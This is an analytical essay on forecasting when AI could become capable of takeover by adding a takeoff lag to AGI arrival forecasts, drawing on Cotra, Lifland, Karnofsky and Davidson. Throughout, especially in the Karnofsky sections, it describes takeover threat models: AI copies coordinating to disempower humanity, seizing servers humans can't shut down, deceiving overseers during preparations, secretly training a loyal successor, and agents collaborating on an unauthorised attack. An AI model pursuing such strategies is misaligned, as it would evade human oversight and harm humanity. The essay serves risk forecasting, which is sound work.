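# Estimating when AI could take over by adding a takeoff lag to AGI timelines

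## Adding a lag to an arrival date: what is being calculated

Most forecasts of advanced AI estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will first exist. People who study the risk of an AI takeover want to know when AI systems could first take control of the future from humanity, even if humanity fought back. Few forecasters estimate that date directly. Most start from a forecast of AGI, or of an AI that can do an AI researcher's job, and add a delay for whatever still has to happen before AI is capable enough, numerous enough or physically independent enough to win. Published delays range from almost nothing to several decades, so two people with the same AGI forecast can differ by decades on when a takeover becomes possible.

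The calculation adds a takeoff lag to an arrival distribution. The arrival distribution is a forecaster's probabilities for the date of a starting milestone, such as AGI. The takeoff lag is the time from that milestone to the level of AI that the forecaster considers capable of takeover. ("Takeoff" is the field's word for the period of fast progress that many researchers expect once AI can do AI research.) The result is an estimate of when AI will be capable of takeover, whether or not it would attempt one. Estimating the probability of an actual takeover also requires estimating the chance that capable systems try.

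### What counts as being able to take over

AI systems reach takeover capability when they could, if they tried, disempower humanity despite its resistance. This is awkward to forecast because a capability that no system exercises may leave no visible trace. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers asking when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but sets the question aside as confusing, partly because it is unclear what would count as a takeover. Forecasters therefore tend to pick a level of AI that is easier to describe and treat reaching it as good enough, and three such endpoints recur.

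The best-known endpoint is superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, he roughly defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median one. This endpoint is appealing because a system so far ahead could presumably win in a way its opponents would not foresee. Its weakness is that the system would still depend on chips, buildings and electricity that people supply.

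A large population of cooperating AIs, each about as good as a capable person, is a lower bar. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has trained one human-level system could run many at once. If the copies cooperate, humanity faces something more like a hostile country than a clever individual. The lag can then be close to zero, since the copies exist almost as soon as the first one does. This assumes that the copies share an aim and that nobody shuts them down while they organise.

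Self-sufficient AI, which Cotra prefers, is the most physical of the endpoints. She means AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she specifies that they would need neither cognitive nor physical labour from humans. AI must actually be doing this work, so if people still ran the power grid, AI would not be self-sufficient even if it could run the grid through robots. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to hand over such work as soon as they can, and a reader who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

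AIs that killed every human before they could maintain their own hardware would also be killing themselves. Takeover in general is less closely tied to self-sufficiency. Cotra concedes in the same post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce those people into building their infrastructure. A date for self-sufficient AI is therefore a date by which the last physical obstacle to takeover has gone, and AIs could become capable of takeover well before then.

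Even with the endpoint settled, "the date of takeover" can mean the date when AIs become able to take over, the point of no return after which humans can no longer prevent it, or the date when the takeover is complete. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, superintelligence appears in December 2027. The next two years look fine to many people, even as an industrial explosion takes place, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories and the growth of physical production accelerates. The AIs kill most of humanity in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the point of no return in late 2027. He said the AIs wait because they lose little by waiting and want to be very sure that their own industrial base can run without people, though he added that the authors had not thought that much about the exact timing. Two forecasters who agree on every event in this story could therefore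 date the takeover to 2027 and 2030 respectively.

The point of no return can come before or after an AI is able to take over. Humans might still be able to switch off a system that would win a fight but has not started one. They might also lose their last chance to prevent a takeover earlier, as in *AI 2027*, where an AI somewhere between AGI and superintelligence secretly trains its successor to serve the older AI's goals while the company still believes it is in charge.

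### The sum

Write A for the arrival date, L for the lag and T for the date of takeover capability. Then T = A + L, and the probability that T comes by some deadline t is

P(T ≤ t) = Σₐ P(A = a) × P(L ≤ t − a)

For each possible arrival date a, we multiply the probability of that date by the chance that the lag fits into the years left until the deadline, then add up the results. Arrival dates after the deadline contribute nothing.

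Some invented numbers show how much the lag matters to a forecast with a 2035 deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in each of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2050. Someone who believes in short lags gives a 50% chance to a lag of half a year, 30% to two years and 20% to ten years. Someone who believes in long lags gives a 20% chance to five years, 40% to fifteen years and 40% to forty years.

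| AGI arrives (25% each) | Years left to 2035 | Chance the short lag fits | Chance the long lag fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7 | 80% | 20% |
| 2031 | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| 2036 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 2050 | none | 0% | 0% |
| **Takeover capability by 2035** | | **40%** | **5%** |

The two people have identical AGI forecasts, but the probabilities they calculate differ by a factor of eight. At later deadlines the ratio shrinks, but the absolute gap stays large. For 2050, the short lag gives 75% and the long lag gives 35%.

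The arrival distribution limits how high the answer can be. In this example, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2035, so the answer for 2035 can't exceed 50%, however short the lag. A critic who thinks a takeover forecast is too high can dispute either input, but one who accepts the AGI dates can dispute only the lag. Someone who thinks AI may never become capable of takeover can assign some probability to a lag that never ends, and the probabilities for T then add up to less than 100%, however late the deadline.

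### When early arrivals bring short lags

The formula above assumes the lag has the same distribution whether AGI arrives in 2028 or in 2050. Without that assumption, each arrival date needs its own lag distribution, and the sum uses the chance that L ≤ t − a given arrival at a.

The correction can be large. If the short-lag believer's overall percentages stay the same but the earliest arrivals get the shortest lags, the arrivals in 2028 and 2031 all get the half-year lag, because together they have 50% of the probability and so does that lag. Every history in which AGI arrives before 2035 then also reaches takeover capability before 2035, which raises the probability of takeover capability by that date from 40% to 50%. If the early arrivals get the longest lags instead, the probability falls to 30%. The proportional effect is greater for the believer in long lags, whose 5% becomes 20% when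 the early arrivals get the short lags and zero when they get the long ones.

Most forecasters who discuss the matter expect early arrival and short lags to go together. Lifland calls them "quite correlated". He reasons that if an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding work, arrives within a year, that is evidence that building it took relatively little additional computing power and few new algorithms. This in turn suggests that the remaining distance to superintelligence is short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly says that if AI research becomes fully automated only around 2045, takeoff will probably be slower than if that had happened earlier.

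*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues in the other direction. It argues that developers can coordinate more easily now than they will be able to later, because only a handful of laboratories are at the frontier, and that coordination would let them move through takeoff more slowly. This is compatible with Lifland's correlation, which concerns how hard the technical problem turns out to be, not what people choose to do about it. A forecaster who expects no deliberate slowdown can ignore the coordination argument, but one who expects governments to step in needs to consider both effects, which may partly cancel.

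Modellers usually handle dependence between the arrival date and the lag by simulating many possible histories, each with its own date and lag, and counting how many reach the endpoint by the deadline. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for both the path to automated coding and the takeoff after it. In the group's mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead adjusted the simulated lags. He thought the model made some takeoffs too long because it leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing hardware. For each history, he drew a maximum lag at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and moved the later milestone earlier if the simulated lag exceeded that maximum. With 25% probability he also imposed a minimum lag of six months, to allow for bottlenecks the model might miss. He then reweighted the histories to match his own view of when automated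 coding will arrive. Each lag stays paired with its own arrival date, so any link between the two in the model survives the adjustment.

### Medians do not add

The median AGI date is the date by which there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Adding the median lag to it usually gives a date that is too early, given the kind of distributions forecasters draw.

The median total wait can be longer than the sum of the median wait for AGI and the median lag after it. Suppose the two are independent, and each is 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. Both medians are 2 years, but the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12, so the median total is 7. A single 6-year delay makes the total at least 7, and the chance of avoiding one both times is only four in nine. Averages do add (3 + 3 = 6), but they are of little use here because small probabilities of very distant dates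 dominate them, and any probability that the event never happens makes them infinite.

Adding the median wait and the median lag would give the correct median total if the two were perfectly dependent. If a wait of 1 always came with a lag of 1, a wait of 2 with a lag of 2 and a wait of 6 with a lag of 6, the possible totals would be 2, 4 and 12, and their median would be 4, the sum of the two medians. The addition becomes less reliable as the link between arrival and lag weakens.

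Lifland's own forecasts provide a real example. In the AXRP interview, he gave median dates of about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He treats TED-AI as a precise version of AGI. The two medians are three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to adding two distributions with long tails. Adding 1.25 years to 2032 gives a date in 2033, almost two years before his median for TED-AI.

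The same thing happens with the next milestone. His median date for superintelligence was about 2036, four years after his median for the automated coder, but his median lag between the two was only two years. He also gave roughly a one-in-five chance that this lag would exceed ten years. Such long lags have little effect on the typical lag, but they push a good part of the arrival distribution for superintelligence into the 2040s and beyond, which makes the median date later. Short lags can't move it earlier by as much, because a lag can't be less than zero.

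The forecasts in the interview predate its release. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in April, moved Lifland's median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid 2030, and the project's medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The interview is still the better source for the arithmetic, because Lifland gives the medians of the dates and of the gap side by side there, but the update better reflects his current expectations.

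### A lag has to start where the arrival forecast stops

Every lag is measured from some milestone, and it makes sense only when added to a forecast of that same milestone. People easily get this wrong because "AGI" can refer to milestones that may be years apart.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, used a strict definition of AGI. The system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine, against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some people use the term even more loosely. Cotra mentions Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because it could not yet do some useful things people do, such as running a vending machine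 at a profit, but said she would not fight hard over such a vague word.

Suppose AI meets a loose definition of AGI in 2028 and a strict one in 2033, and superintelligence arrives in 2034. The lag to superintelligence is then six years under the loose definition and one year under the strict one. Even if two forecasters, one using each definition, get their dates and lags right, adding the strict forecaster's lag to the loose forecaster's date gives 2029, which is five years too early. Adding the loose forecaster's lag to the strict forecaster's date gives 2039, which is five years too late.

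Under a strict definition, skilled judges might still identify an AI by some quirk of its conversation long after it had become good enough at strategy, engineering and hacking to be dangerous. The lag from Samotsvety's milestone to takeover capability could then be negative, which the ceiling in the worked example does not allow for.

Some forecasters guard against mismatches by stating where their forecast ends. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers only the time until AI can automate coding or AI research. Its model does not separate software engineering from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. According to the note, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste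 made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Estimating a takeover date from METR's 2032 forecast requires a lag from another source that starts at automated research.

The arrival date and the lag should assume the same conditions, as well as use the same milestone. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its members had previously not been clear about this, even among themselves. Adding a lag that allows for regulation to an arrival date that rules it out makes sense only if the forecaster believes that governments will not slow AI development before AGI but may intervene afterwards.

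Loose definitions of AGI also distort how long a takeoff people appear to expect. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately forecasting a milder kind of AGI. Because they measure takeoff from this earlier milestone, they appear to expect a longer takeoff than they would report from a stricter starting point.

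### Cotra's three pictures of takeoff

Definitions account for only part of the spread in lags. Cotra's main claim in the post is that the disagreement that used to be about when AGI would arrive is now about how long the lag after it will be. She recalls that a decade ago, people who debated existential risk from AI argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or perhaps as little as twenty years away. Now even relative sceptics about the risk often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it is already here. She suspects they remain unworried because they expect a very long wait after AGI before AI transforms the physical world.

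The classic measure of takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to define and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have advanced computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the last twenty years. If AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at that baseline rate, those fields then make in each calendar year.

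In the fast scenario, full automation of AI research sets off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. Within months, this produces AI vastly more capable than humans. Physical technology barely advances during that time. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the new AI produces technology that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light.

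In the slow picture, AI improves AI in a feedback loop too, but the loop cannot close until AI has also automated everything that goes into making the machines it runs on. Progress is more gradual, and outsiders see signs of it in the physical world before the fully automated scientist exists. Even in this slow picture, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. In their view, automated science will make research modestly faster, or only keep it going at the old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. AGI would then be the next innovation that sustains 2% growth in the leading economies for a while longer, or adds half a percentage point. Slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, institutions and infrastructure, could produce much the same result even if the AI were brilliant. Cotra herself expects far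 more change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, she saw a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

Many policy disputes come from different expectations about how fast technology will advance after AGI. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it became a lead of a few months. A slowdown looks quite valuable to someone who thinks it would give society a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives, but pointless to someone who expects neither for a long time.

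Cotra describes what she suspects sceptics believe, and cites no survey. To isolate the lag, she holds the date of automated science fixed at 2028 in every picture, but she says in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect a later arrival too. If so, real disagreements about takeover dates are wider than her comparison suggests, because those who expect a longer lag would also be adding it to a later date.

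Her yardstick is also better suited to a takeover that needs new weapons or a robot workforce than to the one in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the AIs win the trust of their company and then of the government, and the point of no return comes before the industrial explosion begins. A forecaster who finds that route plausible could expect slow progress in batteries and spacecraft and still put takeover within a year or two of AGI.

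## Karnofsky's copy count: takeover capability with almost no lag

The shortest lags come from an argument that does not require AI to become smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argues that whoever builds the first human-level AI could soon run hundreds of millions of copies of it, and that that many copies could defeat humanity if they tried. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

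The better-known argument, which Karnofsky takes from Bostrom, relies on a superintelligence that can out-plan, out-hack and out-invent all its opponents. Many people reject it because they doubt that extra intelligence gives so much power in an unpredictable world. Karnofsky thinks they should still worry. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an 80,000 Hours interview, he said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human.

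If human-level AI is enough to take over, there is very little lag, and a forecast of takeover capability is almost the same as a forecast of AGI. In the worked example with the 2035 deadline, cutting the lag to zero raises the probability to its maximum of 50%.

### The argument step by step

Karnofsky's argument has five steps:

1. Around 2036, a developer trains a single AI system that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
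2. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power that trained it could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and find ways to use hardware more efficiently. Their number may grow into the billions, and their economy may come to rival the human one.
4. The copies want to disempower humanity, and they coordinate to do it.
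5. They secure property and servers that humans can't shut down, and from there they build up enough military strength to overpower everyone else.

For the fourth step, Karnofsky assumes that humans keep building such AIs "for some weird reason", and he leaves the reason for later essays. So his argument is only about capability. The first two steps produce the population. The third and fifth take time, but he doesn't say how much.

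He also considers a world where cautious humans run only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways, because there would be spare computing power everywhere and little competition for it. A single escaped AI could copy itself onto other machines and earn money to rent more. On this view, limiting the number of copies wouldn't lengthen the lag much unless someone also controlled who could use the rest of the world's computers.

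### Where the hundreds of millions come from

The calculation in the second step is a single division:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

In his footnotes, Karnofsky puts training at 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and running one copy at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He adapted both figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power that advanced AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. Dividing the training compute by the compute one copy uses in a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, gives about 320 million copies, which he rounds to 300 million. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

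Strictly, these are 320 million copy-years of work. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer spread the 10³⁰ FLOP over a year, the same machines could run 320 million copies at once. If training took 100 days, the machines must be faster and could run about 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky chose inputs consistent with early arrival rather than the report's central estimates. He assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in the central estimate. Using the central figure would reduce the population to 32 million. His training compute is about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. He notes that the report's central assumptions would give a larger population, at a later date.

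In Karnofsky's arithmetic, late arrival goes with a short lag, whereas Lifland expects short lags to go with early arrival. If human-level AI is hard to train, it will arrive later, but its developer will need bigger computers to train it and can then run more copies from the first day. Lifland, however, is talking about the remaining distance to superintelligence, so a forecaster who accepts both effects has to decide which is stronger.

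Training the AI takes far more compute than running it because the AI learns inefficiently. As a rule of thumb, training a neural network on a piece of text takes about three times as much compute as having it produce text of the same length. On Karnofsky's numbers, the AI would therefore need roughly 100 million years' worth of experience to reach human level. If it learned as efficiently as a person, its developer would have hardware for far fewer copies, but many other developers could also afford to build it.

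The computing needed to run each copy is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody knows how much a human-level AI will need for each second of useful work. The table shows what happens if a copy needs 10 or 100 times more than Karnofsky assumed. The last column repeats the calculation with an illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest recent models.

| Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year after a 10³⁰ FLOP training run | Copies for a year after a 10²⁷ FLOP training run |
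|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 320,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 32,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | 3,200 |

Karnofsky's conclusion would hold even if each copy needed a hundred times more compute to run than he estimates, since 3.2 million copies would still outnumber the US armed forces. It has much less room for error if human-level AI arrives at something like today's scale of training. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, for each word or word fragment it writes. It then needs about 10¹² FLOP per fragment, so writing 100 fragments a second takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same as Karnofsky's figure. Reasoning models need more compute for the same finished output because they write out long working before they answer. If nine-tenths of the text is working, the requirement rises to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running ten attempts in parallel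 and keeping the best raises it to 10¹⁶. At that rate, today's scale of training would imply about as many copies as a company has staff.

Estimating from prices gives a similar answer. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its Claude model worked on an AI safety research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the work took 800 cumulative hours and cost roughly $18,000 in compute, or about $22.50 an hour. At that price, running one agent around the clock costs nearly $200,000 a year. A developer with $1 billion to spend could run about 5,000 agents for a year, while running 320 million would cost $63 trillion. Prices will presumably fall a long way by the time AI reaches human level, and they would have to for a developer to run as many copies as Karnofsky estimates.

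His training run also requires computing to become much cheaper. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a 2022 critique by the pseudonymous forum writer ukc10014, calculates that 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of world GDP. Cotra's report assumed that developers would be willing to spend at most about $100 billion on a single run by 2040. If the price of computing halved every two and a half to four years, the run would still cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. A developer that rented its machines would need that much again to run the copies for a year. Having a working human-level AI should make the money easy to raise, but raising it and securing the machines could add weeks or months to the lag.

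### Whether copies add up to power

Comparing the copies with a human population assumes that each one adds about as much as another person would. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doubts that hundreds of millions of new workers would be much use within a year. Outside software, an invention earns money only after people have refined physical designs, found components, run trials, won regulatory approval and sold the product. Competitors would lobby to slow this down, and the first developer might have the technology to itself for only six months to two years.

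The critique also raises the question of who would manage the copies. It gives the example of investment banks, where staff often answer to two senior bosses, middle managers spend much of their time settling turf wars, and clients hear similar pitches from different parts of the same firm.

These problems would slow a business more than a takeover. AIs planning a coup don't need a drug to pass its trials, and even by the critique's account, a developer with valuable inventions could raise money before it had anything to sell. More capable AIs could perhaps handle the other problems. Many research questions also need experiments, and that limit is harder to overcome. In AI research, the experiments run on the same chips as the copies, so adding copies leaves less computing power for testing their ideas.

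Anthropic's demonstration is some evidence that copies can work together productively. The nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had about ten times as many working hours, assuming the humans worked a normal week, so the result doesn't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, but it does suggest that a developer can make progress on a problem with a clear score by adding copies. Whether that holds for a million copies, or for problems without a clear score, is unknown. Another caveat is that Anthropic was testing its own product.

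The critique questions the numbers but still calls an AI takeover plausible, and says the argument doesn't need hundreds of millions of copies. It predicts that the United States and China will treat human-level AI as a strategic weapon. Governments would then put the copies to work on military research, drones, mines and surveillance, which produce results sooner than basic science. They might also build hardened research sites with their own power supplies and isolated staff. Such a site could become the protected base that Karnofsky's AIs need.

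If so, a few thousand copies inside a military site could be more dangerous than hundreds of millions on a company's ordinary servers. The lag would depend on how much governments had handed over to AI before it reached human level, and it could be short even if Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies were far too high. The writer calls this a weakly held, non-specialist view, and it rests on a 2022 forecast of great-power rivalry.

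### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments with human-level AI, like that among armed states, wouldn't help if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

The reply assumes that rival developers' AIs would side with one another against their owners. *Trajectories to 2036*, a follow-up by the same critic, objects that Karnofsky implicitly pits all human-level AIs against all humans, a scenario that is hard to assess without considering how people deploy the AIs. Cooperation between copies of one model is more plausible, since they start out identical. But *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* points out that developers may train copies further for different jobs,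 and that models that keep learning after release could become less alike. Even near-identical models might fail to strike bargains or trust one another. Human overseers could also exploit the AIs' attempts to coordinate by reading their messages or posing as fellow conspirators.

Karnofsky was less sure of this step a year later. He told Wiblin and Harris that near-human-level AIs might have goals of their own but coordinate badly, or be unable to reliably overcome humans. They might then cooperate with people a good deal, and people could use them as allies in building more powerful AIs that were also on humanity's side.

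More recent evidence makes coordination more plausible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents had worked together for days on an unauthorised attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another. They all came from one company, however, and Karnofsky's fourth step requires coordination to extend to competing companies' models and to hold while people are actively trying to break it up.

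### Bodies, hiding places and warning signs

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. People on Earth would be right to worry about such a group. AIs could likewise earn money, recruit or threaten human helpers, and operate machines remotely. By then, companies and armies may also have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons.

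This is a good answer to the claim that AIs couldn't do any physical harm. It is less informative about speed, because AIs that work through people can move only as fast as those people do. It also doesn't show that the AIs could keep their own hardware running without people, a separate condition that some forecasters expect to be met much later.

Humans' ability to shut off the servers is a more serious obstacle. When training ends, the copies run on machines whose owner and location are known. Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, humans could drastically reduce their numbers by shutting down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need a base of their own, which human allies might buy or rent for them. He claims that a relatively modest amount of safe property could house a huge number of AIs.

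That claim is more sensitive than the original count to how much compute each copy needs. A top AI chip performs on the order of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run a copy, ten copies could share one chip. A site with 100,000 chips, already a large data centre, would hold a million copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute, the same site would hold 10,000. A hidden workforce of 10,000 capable AIs would be alarming, but it would be far smaller than a civilisation and would have to win by some means other than numbers. The AIs could instead stay on the developer's servers and disguise what they were doing. They would not have to find hardware, but they would have to deceive their overseers throughout their preparations.

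Karnofsky expects warning signs, such as individual AIs getting caught lying, stealing or exploiting security flaws, but he doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using something so profitable. He compares AIs to rebels, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a real chance of winning, so a country can go from peace to civil war quickly.

But humans can mobilise quickly too. Almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people who saw one coming would have a stronger common interest than most sides in a civil war. They would find it hard to tell early which incidents mattered, while companies were still making money from the systems involved.

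### How close to zero the lag is

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives no figure for the lag, but its argument still leaves some, because the copies would have to gather resources and secure a base. The copy count removes only the wait for superintelligence. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky imagined a period of "months or years" between roughly human-level systems and very powerful ones that rapidly advance science and technology. On his copy argument, AI could become capable of takeover before that period ends, but the period indicates the pace he had in mind.

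He also told them that he wouldn't be very worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human level, another at about human level and a third slightly above it, because people could adapt as they went. This seems to conflict with the idea that a large population of human-level AIs is enough to win. The two are compatible if humanity's defences improve enough during those decades to stop a population that could have beaten an unprepared world. Takeover capability would then depend on how suddenly the copies appear as well as on how many there are.

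The remaining lag therefore depends mostly on what the world looks like when human-level AI arrives. If AI agents already run much of the economy and operate military equipment, the new copies would start with a great deal of access, and a lag of weeks or months is defensible. If the first human-level system appears in one closely watched data centre, with few robots outside it to control, the copies would have to acquire everything except their own labour, and a lag of several years is easier to defend.

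## Davidson's growth models: how fast AI could improve itself

A developer with millions of human-level AIs would probably put many of them to work on AI research. If they built a better AI, which then did better research, the copies in Karnofsky's argument might not stay at human level for long. Most forecasts of a short lag between AGI and superintelligence depend on this feedback loop. Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy and later wrote for the research group Forethought, has done much of the research on how fast the loop would run. He uses models from growth economics, which studies whether each new idea makes the next one easier or harder to find.

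### The 2023 takeoff model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, estimates the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, and that an organisation could make the necessary adjustments within a year if it made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies needed. Both points depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

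The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as automated driving, could account for it. He thought 50% was too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

He measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms:

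effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with a tenth of the computing, effective compute has risen tenfold even though the chips are the same. The length of takeoff is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do 100%, divided by how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he found anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible.

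The evidence on the size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them is weak and mixed. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson doubted that chimps could do even 20% of human tasks, so a modest increase in scale might be enough to close the gap. But AI's strengths are very uneven, so its speed and memory might let it automate the first 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

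Davidson reached his estimate in stages. If effective compute in the largest training run grew by half an order of magnitude a year, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Modelling more carefully how quickly people can expand investment lengthened this to about twelve. Allowing AI to automate part of the research on software and hardware, and to enlarge the economy that pays for it, cut the estimate to about five. Finally, he ran the model many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty about them, and the median fell to about three years.

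The feedback from automation thus more than halves the length of takeoff, even though it starts small. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up the research by a factor of only about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. The tasks AI can't yet do limit the overall pace, so the largest gains come when few of those tasks are left.

The report gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the page that accompanies the interactive version, gives a median of 3.6 years, a small difference compared with the report's range.

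A more important uncertainty is how hard AGI is to train. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. With that median, he gave probabilities of about 25% for a takeoff of less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP, they would have been about 40%, 70% and 90%. If AGI is easy to train, the gap between it and weaker AI can't be very large. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap just by using more of them.

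### Before AGI and after it

The interval of about three years ends at AGI, so adding it to an AGI date would count the same years twice. Davidson separately estimated that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people choose to go slower. He reasoned that AGI would increase the effort in software research more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. This was a side estimate in a report that focused on the period before AGI.

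Even that year may be too long a lag for estimating when AI could take over. Davidson wrote that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, AI would very likely be able to permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. He also expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. On his view, AI most likely becomes capable of takeover shortly before AGI. The lag would then be zero or slightly negative if measured from AGI, and a few years if measured from the 20% milestone.

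Takeoff speed also affects when AGI arrives. When Davidson held the difficulty of AGI fixed and shortened takeoff by two years, AGI arrived three years later. With a shorter takeoff, AI capable of speeding up research appears later, so humans do more of the work unaided. A forecaster who replaces a slow takeoff with a fast one should therefore check whether the old AGI date is still consistent with it.

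### What newer data do to the dates

The report's median date for AGI was 2043, while the accompanying page gives 2045. The 2043 date is ten years earlier than the one in Cotra's biological anchors report, 2053, even though Davidson used the same assumptions about how much training AGI needs. His model added larger budgets, AI's help with research, and the possibility of using huge amounts of computing power to get more out of systems short of AGI.

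Newer estimates of the inputs point to even earlier dates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. Davidson assumed that efficiency would roughly double each year. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies efficiency by about 1,000, while tripling multiplies it by about 59,000. The computing power used for training has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

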